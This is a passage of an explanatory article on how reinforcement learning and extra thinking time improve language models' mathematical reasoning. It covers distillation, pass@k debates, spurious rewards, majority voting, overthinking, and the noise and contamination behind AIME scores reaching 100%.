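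DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models, a technique called distillation. These models learned only by imitating the examples, without reinforcement learning. Their AIME 2024 scores ranged from 28.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% for one with 32 billion. GPT-4o, then a leading chat model from OpenAI, scored 9.3%. Distillation worked much better for small models than direct reinforcement learning, which brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to only 47.0%.

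Other teams then applied reinforcement learning to distilled models. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which scored 69.8% on AIME 2024, up from 55.5% for the distilled model it started from. Retesting did not confirm many of the smaller claimed gains. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examined several models built on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and found a robust improvement in only one, DeepScaleR. Two others improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025. Noise may explain some of these results. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of one distilled model gave scores from 60% to 80% on AIME 2024.

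### Does the trained model solve anything new?

DeepSeek's results do not show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before or made it more likely to use solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem.

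Whether training appears to help can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in 200 attempts on average. After training, it solves the first problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 0.5% to 45%, but its pass@1024 falls from over 99% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all with publicly available trained versions. The trained models were clearly ahead on one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in every group of models and every benchmark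 they tested, including programming problems and mathematics problems with images.

The gap also widened as training went on. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found only small differences between them. With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model however many attempts each had, so it had apparently learned something from R1 that the base model lacked.

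Models can pass this kind of test by lucky guessing. On an AIME problem, 1,024 random guesses would include the right number about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME 2024 problems that each model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

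Less evidence supports the claim that trained models use only reasoning paths already present in the base model. Yue and colleagues found that the base model was very likely to write the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. They also left open whether much longer training would let a trained model overtake its base.

Even if training added no new ability, it is still very useful in practice, because few users can check hundreds of attempts to find the correct one.

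### Longer and more varied training

Other researchers replied that the result depends on how long the training lasts and on what the base model can already do. ProRL, a 2025 study, reported that prolonged training widened the range of problems a model could solve, especially where the base model had done poorly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also take a model beyond what its base model can do.

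In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in the same models. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common outcome matched Yue and colleagues' result, with pass@1 rising and pass@1024 (the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts) falling. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a set of programming contests.

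Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions. The trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used binary search, a faster method that repeatedly halves the search range.

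A strategy missing from 16 attempts may still turn up in 1,000, so its absence from the 16 doesn't prove that training created it. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, pass@1024 can rise without any new strategies because training favours strategies that work on the training problems and suppresses the rest. This helps on some new problems and hurts on others. If training raises a valid strategy's frequency from once in 5,000 attempts to once in 100, the chance of success within 1,024 attempts rises from about 19% to almost 100%. Pass@N can therefore show that a trained model can now solve a problem within a realistic number of attempts, but not whether the underlying idea is new.

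Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined how individual tokens contribute to the gain from reinforcement learning. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3% on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They then had the base model write the answers, but replaced its next token wherever the trained model preferred a different one. Replacing about 4% of tokens raised the score to 18.4%, which recovered about nine-tenths of the gain.

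The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%. Most of the improvement came from choices later in the solution, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce it. Zhang and colleagues also could not get the gain on AIME by adjusting the sampling to favour text that was already likely under the base model. For this model, then, reinforcement learning changed a small number of choices, each of which affected everything written after it, rather than only strengthening the base model's existing tendencies.

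The mixed method also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore be partly a side effect of current training methods, and better methods could avoid it. The mixed method requires too much computation for ordinary use, because both models have to run for every token.

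### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a more basic doubt, which was whether the rewards had to carry any information at all. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured its improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
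| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own samples | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. The model couldn't run the code, but it did better when it wrote some. During training with spurious rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose from about 65% to over 90%, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

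Random rewards should push equally towards and away from the model's existing habit, so something else must favour that habit. *Spurious Rewards* points to the clip function in GRPO. If ε is 0.2, the upper limit is 1.2 times a token's probability before the update. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach that limit, because it would be above 100%, but a token with a probability of 1% reaches it at 1.2%. The limit therefore holds back increases in unlikely tokens but not in likely ones, which over many updates can strengthen what the model already tended to write.

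*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the result to contamination and to the prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Much of the apparent gain also came from adapting to the prompt's template, since the untrained model did about as well without one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a related criticism of several reinforcement learning papers, including the one that reported this result. They argued that the starting scores were too low, so better prompting alone could have produced part of the reported gain.

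*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation and links the effect to changes in how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

The effect is much weaker outside the original setting. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two of the tasks tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt itself can draw out useful behaviour for training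 to reinforce.

These results are a good reason to distrust gains measured on Qwen2.5 models and older tests, but they don't explain away reinforcement learning in general. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at several points in its training on mathematics:

| Training steps | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
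|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| 100 | 55.0% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| 500 | 58.8% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| 1,200 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 62.5% |

Qwen3 came out in 2025, so its base model can't have memorised the 2026 problems, yet training raised its scores on them as much as on the older ones. Most of the improvement came in the first 100 steps. This fits the idea that training first draws out ability the base model already has, although the scores were still rising after 1,200 steps.

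### How gains grow with computation

Companies publish little about how much computation they now use for reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek has released some figures. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H800 chips, and R1 and its training data took another 46,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $294,000, excluding the cost of the base model.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied what further spending buys. It found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve as computation C increases:

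pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the amount of computation that yields half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model with a starting pass rate of 20%, a ceiling of 80% and a B of 1 would reach 50% at C_mid, but only about 75% with ten times as much computation.

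Curves fitted to the early part of a training run closely predicted its later results, so developers can compare methods without completing every full run. Some methods that did better with little computation did worse at large scale, so small experiments can mislead researchers unless they extrapolate the whole curve. The performance ceiling depends on the combination of model, method and problems, and a different training recipe can change it. Cheng and colleagues found that such forecasts were less reliable for some training mixtures and subjects than for others.

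The same caution applies to the dispute over new ability. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, while R1-Zero had 671 billion parameters and was trained for 10,400 steps. Researchers outside the leading companies can't repeat these comparisons on the strongest models of 2026 because the companies don't release the base models needed.

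## Does more thinking time buy better answers?

A trained reasoning model can give better answers if it uses more test-time compute, either to write one longer chain of thought or to make many separate attempts from which a person or program then chooses. In a longer chain, the model can build on earlier steps and correct its mistakes, but the user has to wait for it to finish. Separate attempts can run at the same time on different machines, so they take little longer than a single one. But no attempt benefits from what the others found, and the extra attempts help only if there is a good way to choose the best one.

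OpenAI's o1 improved with both. OpenAI plotted its accuracy on AIME problems against thinking time on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computation by the same amount. Accuracy rose smoothly on that scale, which means that later gains took far more computation than earlier ones. OpenAI also tried many attempts per problem on AIME 2024:

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
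|---|---|---|---|
| One sample per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Majority vote of 64 samples | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Best of 1,000 samples, ranked by a learned scorer | – | – | 93% |

On a 15-question exam, o1's three scores amount to 11.1, 12.5 and 13.9 correct answers. OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, which matches neither figure in its appendix, but all three figures are far below o1's scores. Even a vote of 64 GPT-4o answers did much worse than a single o1 answer, so repeated attempts did not make up for the lack of training to reason.

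Going from one sample to 64 raised o1's score by 1.4 correct answers per exam. Going from 64 to 1,000 added another 1.4, but OpenAI also changed how it chose the final answer, so the figures don't show how much of the second gain came from the extra samples.

### Majority voting

Wang and colleagues at Google introduced majority voting for chains of thought in 2022. They reasoned that a hard problem often has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while faulty chains of thought tend to reach different wrong answers. The correct answer can therefore be the most common one even if the model usually gets the problem wrong. The method raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K by about 18 percentage points.

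Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time. What happens in a vote depends on the other 60%:

| How the wrong answers are spread | One sample | Vote of 64 | Vote of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six wrong answers, each appearing 10% of the time | 40% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| One wrong answer appearing 50% of the time, others 10% | 40% | about 20% | almost 0% |

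When errors are scattered, the correct answer gets about 26 of 64 votes and each wrong one about 6. When most errors are the same wrong answer, that answer gets 32 votes and beats the correct one, which still gets about 26. Taking more samples then makes the result worse, because the correct answer is less likely to win by chance.

In OpenAI's results on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, voting raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions it lowered the score from 69.2% to 68.4%. A likely reason is that o1 tended to make the same mistakes each time, perhaps because it lacked some piece of knowledge. The format may also have limited the gain, since wrong answers can't scatter widely among a few options, but it can't be the whole explanation because voting raised GPT-4o's score on the same test by 5.5 points.

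### Choosing among many attempts

Choosing among attempts is easy when a program can test each one. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students with six problems and up to 50 submissions for each. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose which to submit using the contest's public test cases, tests the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while submitting candidates at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 points, enough for a gold medal. It needed no selection method then because the contest's grader in effect picked out the programs that worked.

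An AIME answer is just a number, and nothing about it reveals whether it is right. A learned scorer can judge the reasoning behind it, but it makes mistakes, and those mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and that another 0.1% contain an error so plausible that the scorer ranks them above any correct attempt. The chance of ending up with the correct answer is then:

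| Attempts | With a perfect checker | With the imperfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 57% |
| 300 | 95% | 70% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | under 1% |

More attempts help at first because one of them is more likely to be correct. Beyond a few hundred, they mainly make it more likely that the scorer will give a wrong answer a high score. Cobbe and colleagues saw this in 2021 when they used a second model to choose among GSM8K solutions. Accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. OpenAI's scorer was evidently good enough to be useful with 1,000 samples on AIME, though OpenAI did not report whether fewer would have done as well.

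In 2024, shortly before o1 came out, Snell and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between revising one answer repeatedly and exploring separate attempts. Revision worked better on easier questions, while harder questions called for more separate attempts. Choosing the mix by difficulty matched the results of picking the best of many samples, with about a quarter of the computation. In some comparisons, extra thinking let a small model beat one 14 times its size, but it helped very little on the hardest questions. The models they studied had not been trained with the kind of reinforcement learning used for o1, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

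### Parallel thinking in commercial models

OpenAI used parallel thinking to get a much-discussed result before companies sold it as a product. In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview of its o3 model tested on ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reports scores of 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The higher score took 172 times as much computation.

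In 2025, both OpenAI and Google began offering parallel thinking to paying users. OpenAI described GPT-5 Pro as using parallel test-time compute. Google said its Deep Think mode generates many ideas at once, considers them together and can revise or combine them before it answers. Deep Think may therefore do more than choose among finished attempts, but neither company's description gave the number of attempts or explained how the system reaches its answer. The 2026 article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model as GPT-5.5, except that it processes its reasoning tokens in parallel.

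OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* compares two generations of models with their Pro versions. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and GDPval compares the model's work on professional tasks with that of human experts:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath v1, Tiers 1–3 | 47.6% | 50.0% | 51.7% | 52.4% |
| FrontierMath v1, Tier 4 | 27.1% | 38.0% | 35.4% | 39.6% |
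| BrowseComp | 82.7% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | 83.0% | 82.0% | 84.9% | 82.3% |

The Pro versions did clearly better on BrowseComp, where a fact is much easier to confirm than to find. They did slightly worse on GDPval, where the output is a piece of work such as a report, with no single right answer to check it against. These results fit the idea that choosing among candidate answers is the difficult part, but four tests are too few to establish it. The FrontierMath gains are uneven, and GPT-5.5 Pro's lead on Tier 4 is only about two problems.

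Parallel modes can also be poor value. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* reports mid-2025 results in which o3-pro scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $7.55 per puzzle, while the ordinary o3 scored 6.5% at $0.83. The difference is only a couple of puzzles and could be due to chance, but the results show no benefit from the ninefold price. Newer models can also make an expensive mode unnecessary. By 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at $1.87 per puzzle, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, while Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62.

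### What higher effort settings add

The clearest way to measure the value of extra thinking is to run one model at several effort settings on the same test. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes such results for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
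| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | – | – |

On ARC-AGI-2, moving from low to medium effort added 9.5 points for an extra 71 cents per puzzle, and moving from medium to high added 0.4 points for an extra 35 cents. The maximum setting has no score on that test because the company's online interface kept timing out. On ARC-AGI-1, the maximum setting cost more than twice as much as high effort and scored half a point higher.

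Scores can level off because a test has few unsolved problems left, which may explain part of the pattern on ARC-AGI-1. It doesn't explain the pattern on ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.8 was still failing more than a quarter of the puzzles. Other models have since solved most of those, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for GPT-6.2. Opus 4.8 seems to have come close to the limit of what it could do by thinking longer, and going further took a better model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

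More thinking doesn't always cost more, however. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games in which players have to discover the rules and goals for themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results at six effort settings in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other one, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The costs are for a whole run:

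| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In both harnesses, the maximum effort setting cost the least. A likely reason is that a model that works out the rules early needs fewer turns, and each turn is a paid request. But performance did not rise steadily with effort. In the standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

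The harness mattered much more than the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% at its lowest effort setting, far above its best score in the standard harness. On a long task, then, giving a model access to its earlier work can help more than having it think longer at each turn.

### Overthinking

Some extra thinking is wasted. ARC Prize (2025) describes a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000, more than 1,400 times as many. ARC Prize found that higher reasoning modes generally use more tokens, whether or not the puzzle requires them. The extra text gives a model more room to explore and check, which helps on hard puzzles but only raises the cost of easy ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often misjudge how much thinking a problem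 needs, writing at great length about simple problems and reasoning too little about complex ones.

Researchers use "overthinking" to mean both this waste and cases where further reasoning makes answers worse. Much of the evidence for harm comes from comparing long and short responses. *Know When to Stop* (2026) examined 960 attempts by a small Nemotron model at the AIME 2024 problems and found that accuracy fell steadily as responses got longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 312 long responses from R1-32B and found that the 71% containing a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" were 12% less accurate than the rest.

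Comparisons like these can't show that the extra thinking caused the errors, because models write more when a problem is hard. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 80% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 90% with 8,000, and a hard one 10% of the time with 16,000 tokens and 30% with 32,000. More thinking helps on both problems, yet the short responses are far more accurate than the long ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* acknowledges that response length correlates with difficulty and uncertainty. The same objection applies to its result about reconsidering, since a model may reconsider more often when its first answer is doubtful.

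A better test is to interrupt a chain of thought at different points and see what the model would answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did this repeatedly with six models on four groups of benchmarks. Depending on the model, 41% to 74% of the thinking came after accuracy peaked. Most late steps changed nothing, but by the end accuracy had dropped 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. The models that did the most thinking after the peak did not necessarily lose the most accuracy.

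This is stronger evidence of harm because it compares a model with itself on the same problem. But the loss is probably an upper limit on what users could recover by stopping earlier, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high and a model cannot identify its peak partway through a problem. The point of greatest waste also varied widely between attempts at the same question, so a fixed token limit would stop some attempts too late and others too early.

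One explanation for the harm is that errors accumulate. Breaking a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but each one is another chance to go wrong. If every step carries a 1% risk of an error that the model never corrects, a 50-step solution has a 61% chance of avoiding such errors and a 100-step solution only 37%. Together, these two effects should make accuracy rise with length at first and then fall. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern, and that they found the best length gets shorter as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the harm to the limited capacity of a model's attention to keep track of a long chain.

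A response can also be long because the model keeps abandoning one approach for another. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Deterministic Horizon*, called this underthinking. On difficult tests that included AIME 2024, incorrect responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought 418% more often. Cutting such a response short would save money but wouldn't fix the mistake, because the model needed to stay with a promising approach for longer. *Know When to Stop* therefore proposes training that discourages only self-reflection that tends to end in wrong answers and keeps the kinds that help a model correct its errors.

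## How did AIME scores reach 100%, and what does a perfect score show?

DeepSeek and OpenAI both used AIME to show that reinforcement learning and longer thinking improved their models. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the 2025 exam. According to *AIME*, a results page from the AI testing company Vals AI, students who take the exam come from the top 5% in an earlier contest, the AMC 12. Even so, a typical student answers only four to six of the 15 questions correctly. The questions get harder as the exam goes on, and the best students advance to the USA Mathematical Olympiad.

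The first problem of AIME I in 2025 was to add up all the number bases b, greater than 9, in which "17" divides "97". In base b, "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7. The solution takes four steps:

1. Rewrite 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56.
2. Since b + 7 always divides 9(b + 7), it divides the whole expression only when it also divides 56.
3. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 is at least 17, which leaves 28 and 56.
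4. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and the answer is 70.

The grader checks only the final answer, 70. A short computer program could find it without this algebra by trying every base up to 1,000, so it matters whether a model could run code during the test.

### From 12% to 100%

Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run *MathArena*, a project that tests models on mathematics contests. They gave each model four attempts at every AIME 2025 problem, without tools, and averaged the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) also reports scores without tools, at the highest reasoning effort. Vals AI ran each model eight times on the 2024 and 2025 exams, which together have 60 problems.

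| Model | Release | AIME 2025, no tools | Tester | Vals AI, 2024 and 2025 exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 11.7% | MathArena | 11.9% and 14.0% (two versions) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 81.7% | MathArena | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 70.0% | MathArena | 74.0% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 89.2% | MathArena | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95.0% | MathArena | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 94.0% | OpenAI | 93.3% |
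| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 95.0% | Google | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 100.0% | OpenAI | 96.9% |

The largest jump came with the first reasoning models. GPT-4o solved fewer than two questions per exam, and o1 solved about twelve. For comparison, the top 1% of students in 2025 scored 84.4%, or between twelve and thirteen questions. Models took another year to get the last few questions right.

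OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 in a research environment and warns that the output there may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. OpenAI doesn't say how many times it ran the test. A single run on 30 problems can score 93.3% or 96.7% but nothing in between, so GPT-5.1's 94.0% must be an average over several runs. GPT-5.2's 100.0% is probably an average too.

Other testers got slightly lower scores. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news article about the launch, reports 99% on AIME 2025 for GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting and 96% for Gemini 3 Pro. Vals AI's 96.9% for GPT-5.2 represents 465 correct answers in 480 attempts. This score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's because half of the attempts were on the 2024 exam, and Vals AI notes that scores can differ considerably between the two years. Vals AI also doesn't list an effort setting for GPT-5.2. All three results fit a model that solves nearly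 every AIME problem on nearly every attempt, with the exact score depending on the exam, the settings and some luck.

### How much luck there is in a score

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of solving each of N problems. The standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on one run and its true ability, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

For a model that solves 90% of problems on a 30-problem exam, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. A one-point gap between two such models is therefore well within chance variation. Two equally good models at this level would differ by at least three problems, or ten points, in over a quarter of single-run comparisons.

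A perfect score on a single run is also weaker evidence than it looks:

| Chance of solving each problem | Standard error of one run | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5 points | 4% |
| 95% | 4.0 points | 21% |
| 97% | 3.1 points | 40% |
| 99% | 1.8 points | 74% |

Repeated runs quickly distinguish these cases. A model with a 97% chance of solving each problem has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight perfect runs in a row. But even a model that achieves this might do worse on another year's exam if it includes a type of problem the model usually gets wrong.

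This affects how to read published margins of error. Balunović and colleagues report GPT-5's score as 95.0% ± 3.9 points, a 95% confidence interval. The formula gives that margin if N is 120, which counts all four attempts at each of the 30 problems as separate evidence. But a model's attempts at the same problem tend to have the same result, so they carry less information than attempts at four different problems. If N is 30, the margin is 7.8 points. The true uncertainty about how GPT-5 would do on similar exams lies between the two.

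Rankings can be unstable. In the table of scores, o1 beat DeepSeek-R1 by almost 12 points on MathArena's test but trailed it by 2.5 points on Vals AI's.

Smaller models' scores vary even more because they are closer to 50%, where the standard error is largest. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 5 to 15 points across models and tests, and AIME 2024 was among the noisiest tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on an exam of this size.

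Averaging doesn't remove every source of variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that:

- changing the temperature moved average scores by up to 15 points;
- running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points;
- switching the evaluation software changed one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%;
- cutting off long answers, or leaving out the template that a model saw in training, lowered scores.

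These effects are probably smaller for the leading models, which get few answers wrong. When Balunović and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from four models on another contest, averages of four runs varied little. But settings can still matter a lot. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a library of AI tests, reports 76.7% for GPT-5 nano and only 40.0% for the newer GPT-5.4 nano. The standard errors are 7.9 and 9.1 points, so the 37-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On Vals AI's test of the older exams, the newer model scored higher, 88.8% to 81.2%. One possible reason is that the two testers allowed GPT-5.4 nano different amounts of thinking.

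The wording of a prompt can also lower a model's score. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Benchmarks* that they got much lower scores for Gemini 3 Flash than Google had reported. They traced the gap to the phrase "think step by step" in their prompt, the same instruction that had helped GPT-3 so much in 2022.

### Testing models on new contests

Developers can contaminate a test without training on its problems by using its scores to choose between training methods or model versions. MathArena avoids most contamination of either kind by testing models on contests that have just taken place. Its researchers copy the problems from the original source, check them by hand and run the models within hours or, at most, a few days. Each model gets four attempts per problem at the settings its developer recommends. A program extracts the final answers and compares them with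 the key, a language model makes the same comparison separately, and a person reviews any answer on which the two disagree. MathArena also flags any model that came out after the contest, because its training data might include the problems.

To look for contamination in the 2024 exam, Balunović and colleagues compared each model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, using students' results to adjust for any difference in difficulty. If students at a certain percentile scored 60% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, a model that scored 70% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 one. Most models did 10–20% better on AIME 2024 than this comparison predicted. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the makers of Qwen, had the largest gap, beating the prediction by nearly 60%. The same comparison on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest, showed a much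 smaller discrepancy.

This is good evidence that AIME 2024 scores were too high, but it is uncertain by how much. The method assumes that a change in difficulty affects models and students alike. If the 2025 exam had more problems that are hard for models but not for students, the models would appear contaminated even if they had never seen the 2024 problems. MathArena's results by subject suggest that this could happen, since most models did worse on geometry and combinatorics than on algebra and number theory.

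Retests of small models support the suspicion. Hochlehnert and colleagues examined LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning. The training raised its AIME 2024 score from 20.7% to 30.7%, but its AIME 2025 score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Another version, Oat-Zero, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 exam and 0.1 on the 2025 exam. If the training had improved the models' general ability in contest mathematics, more of the gain should have appeared on the 2025 exam.

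A new exam may still contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunović and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to look for earlier versions of the AIME 2025 problems. They list eight of the 30 as having appeared online in similar form, including two that the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos had already reported. One of the eight was the problem about number bases. Someone had already asked on Quora in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, so anyone who remembered the reply would only need to discard the small bases and add up the rest.

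Other matches were looser. The second problem of AIME II was to add up all positive integers n for which n + 2 divides 3(n + 3)(n² + 9). Setting n to −2 turns the product into 3 × 1 × 13 = 39, which leaves the same remainder as the original product when divided by n + 2. So n + 2 must divide 39. Since n is positive, n + 2 is 3, 13 or 39, and the answer is 1 + 11 + 37 = 49. The earlier problem, on a mathematics forum, had different expressions and a different answer, but the same trick solves it. Memorising the earlier answer would not help a model with the new problem, but learning the method would, as it does for students who practise on past papers.

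### How much of the rise contamination can explain

Contamination can't explain most of the rise in AIME scores, which happened before anyone could have trained on the 2025 problems. The MAA held AIME I on 6 February 2025 and AIME II on 12 February. OpenAI had released o3-mini on 31 January, and at high effort it scored 86.7% on MathArena's test, compared with 11.7% for GPT-4o. The difference is 75 of the 88 points between GPT-4o and a perfect score. The original o1 also came out before the exam and scored 81.7%, higher than the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for it on AIME 2024.

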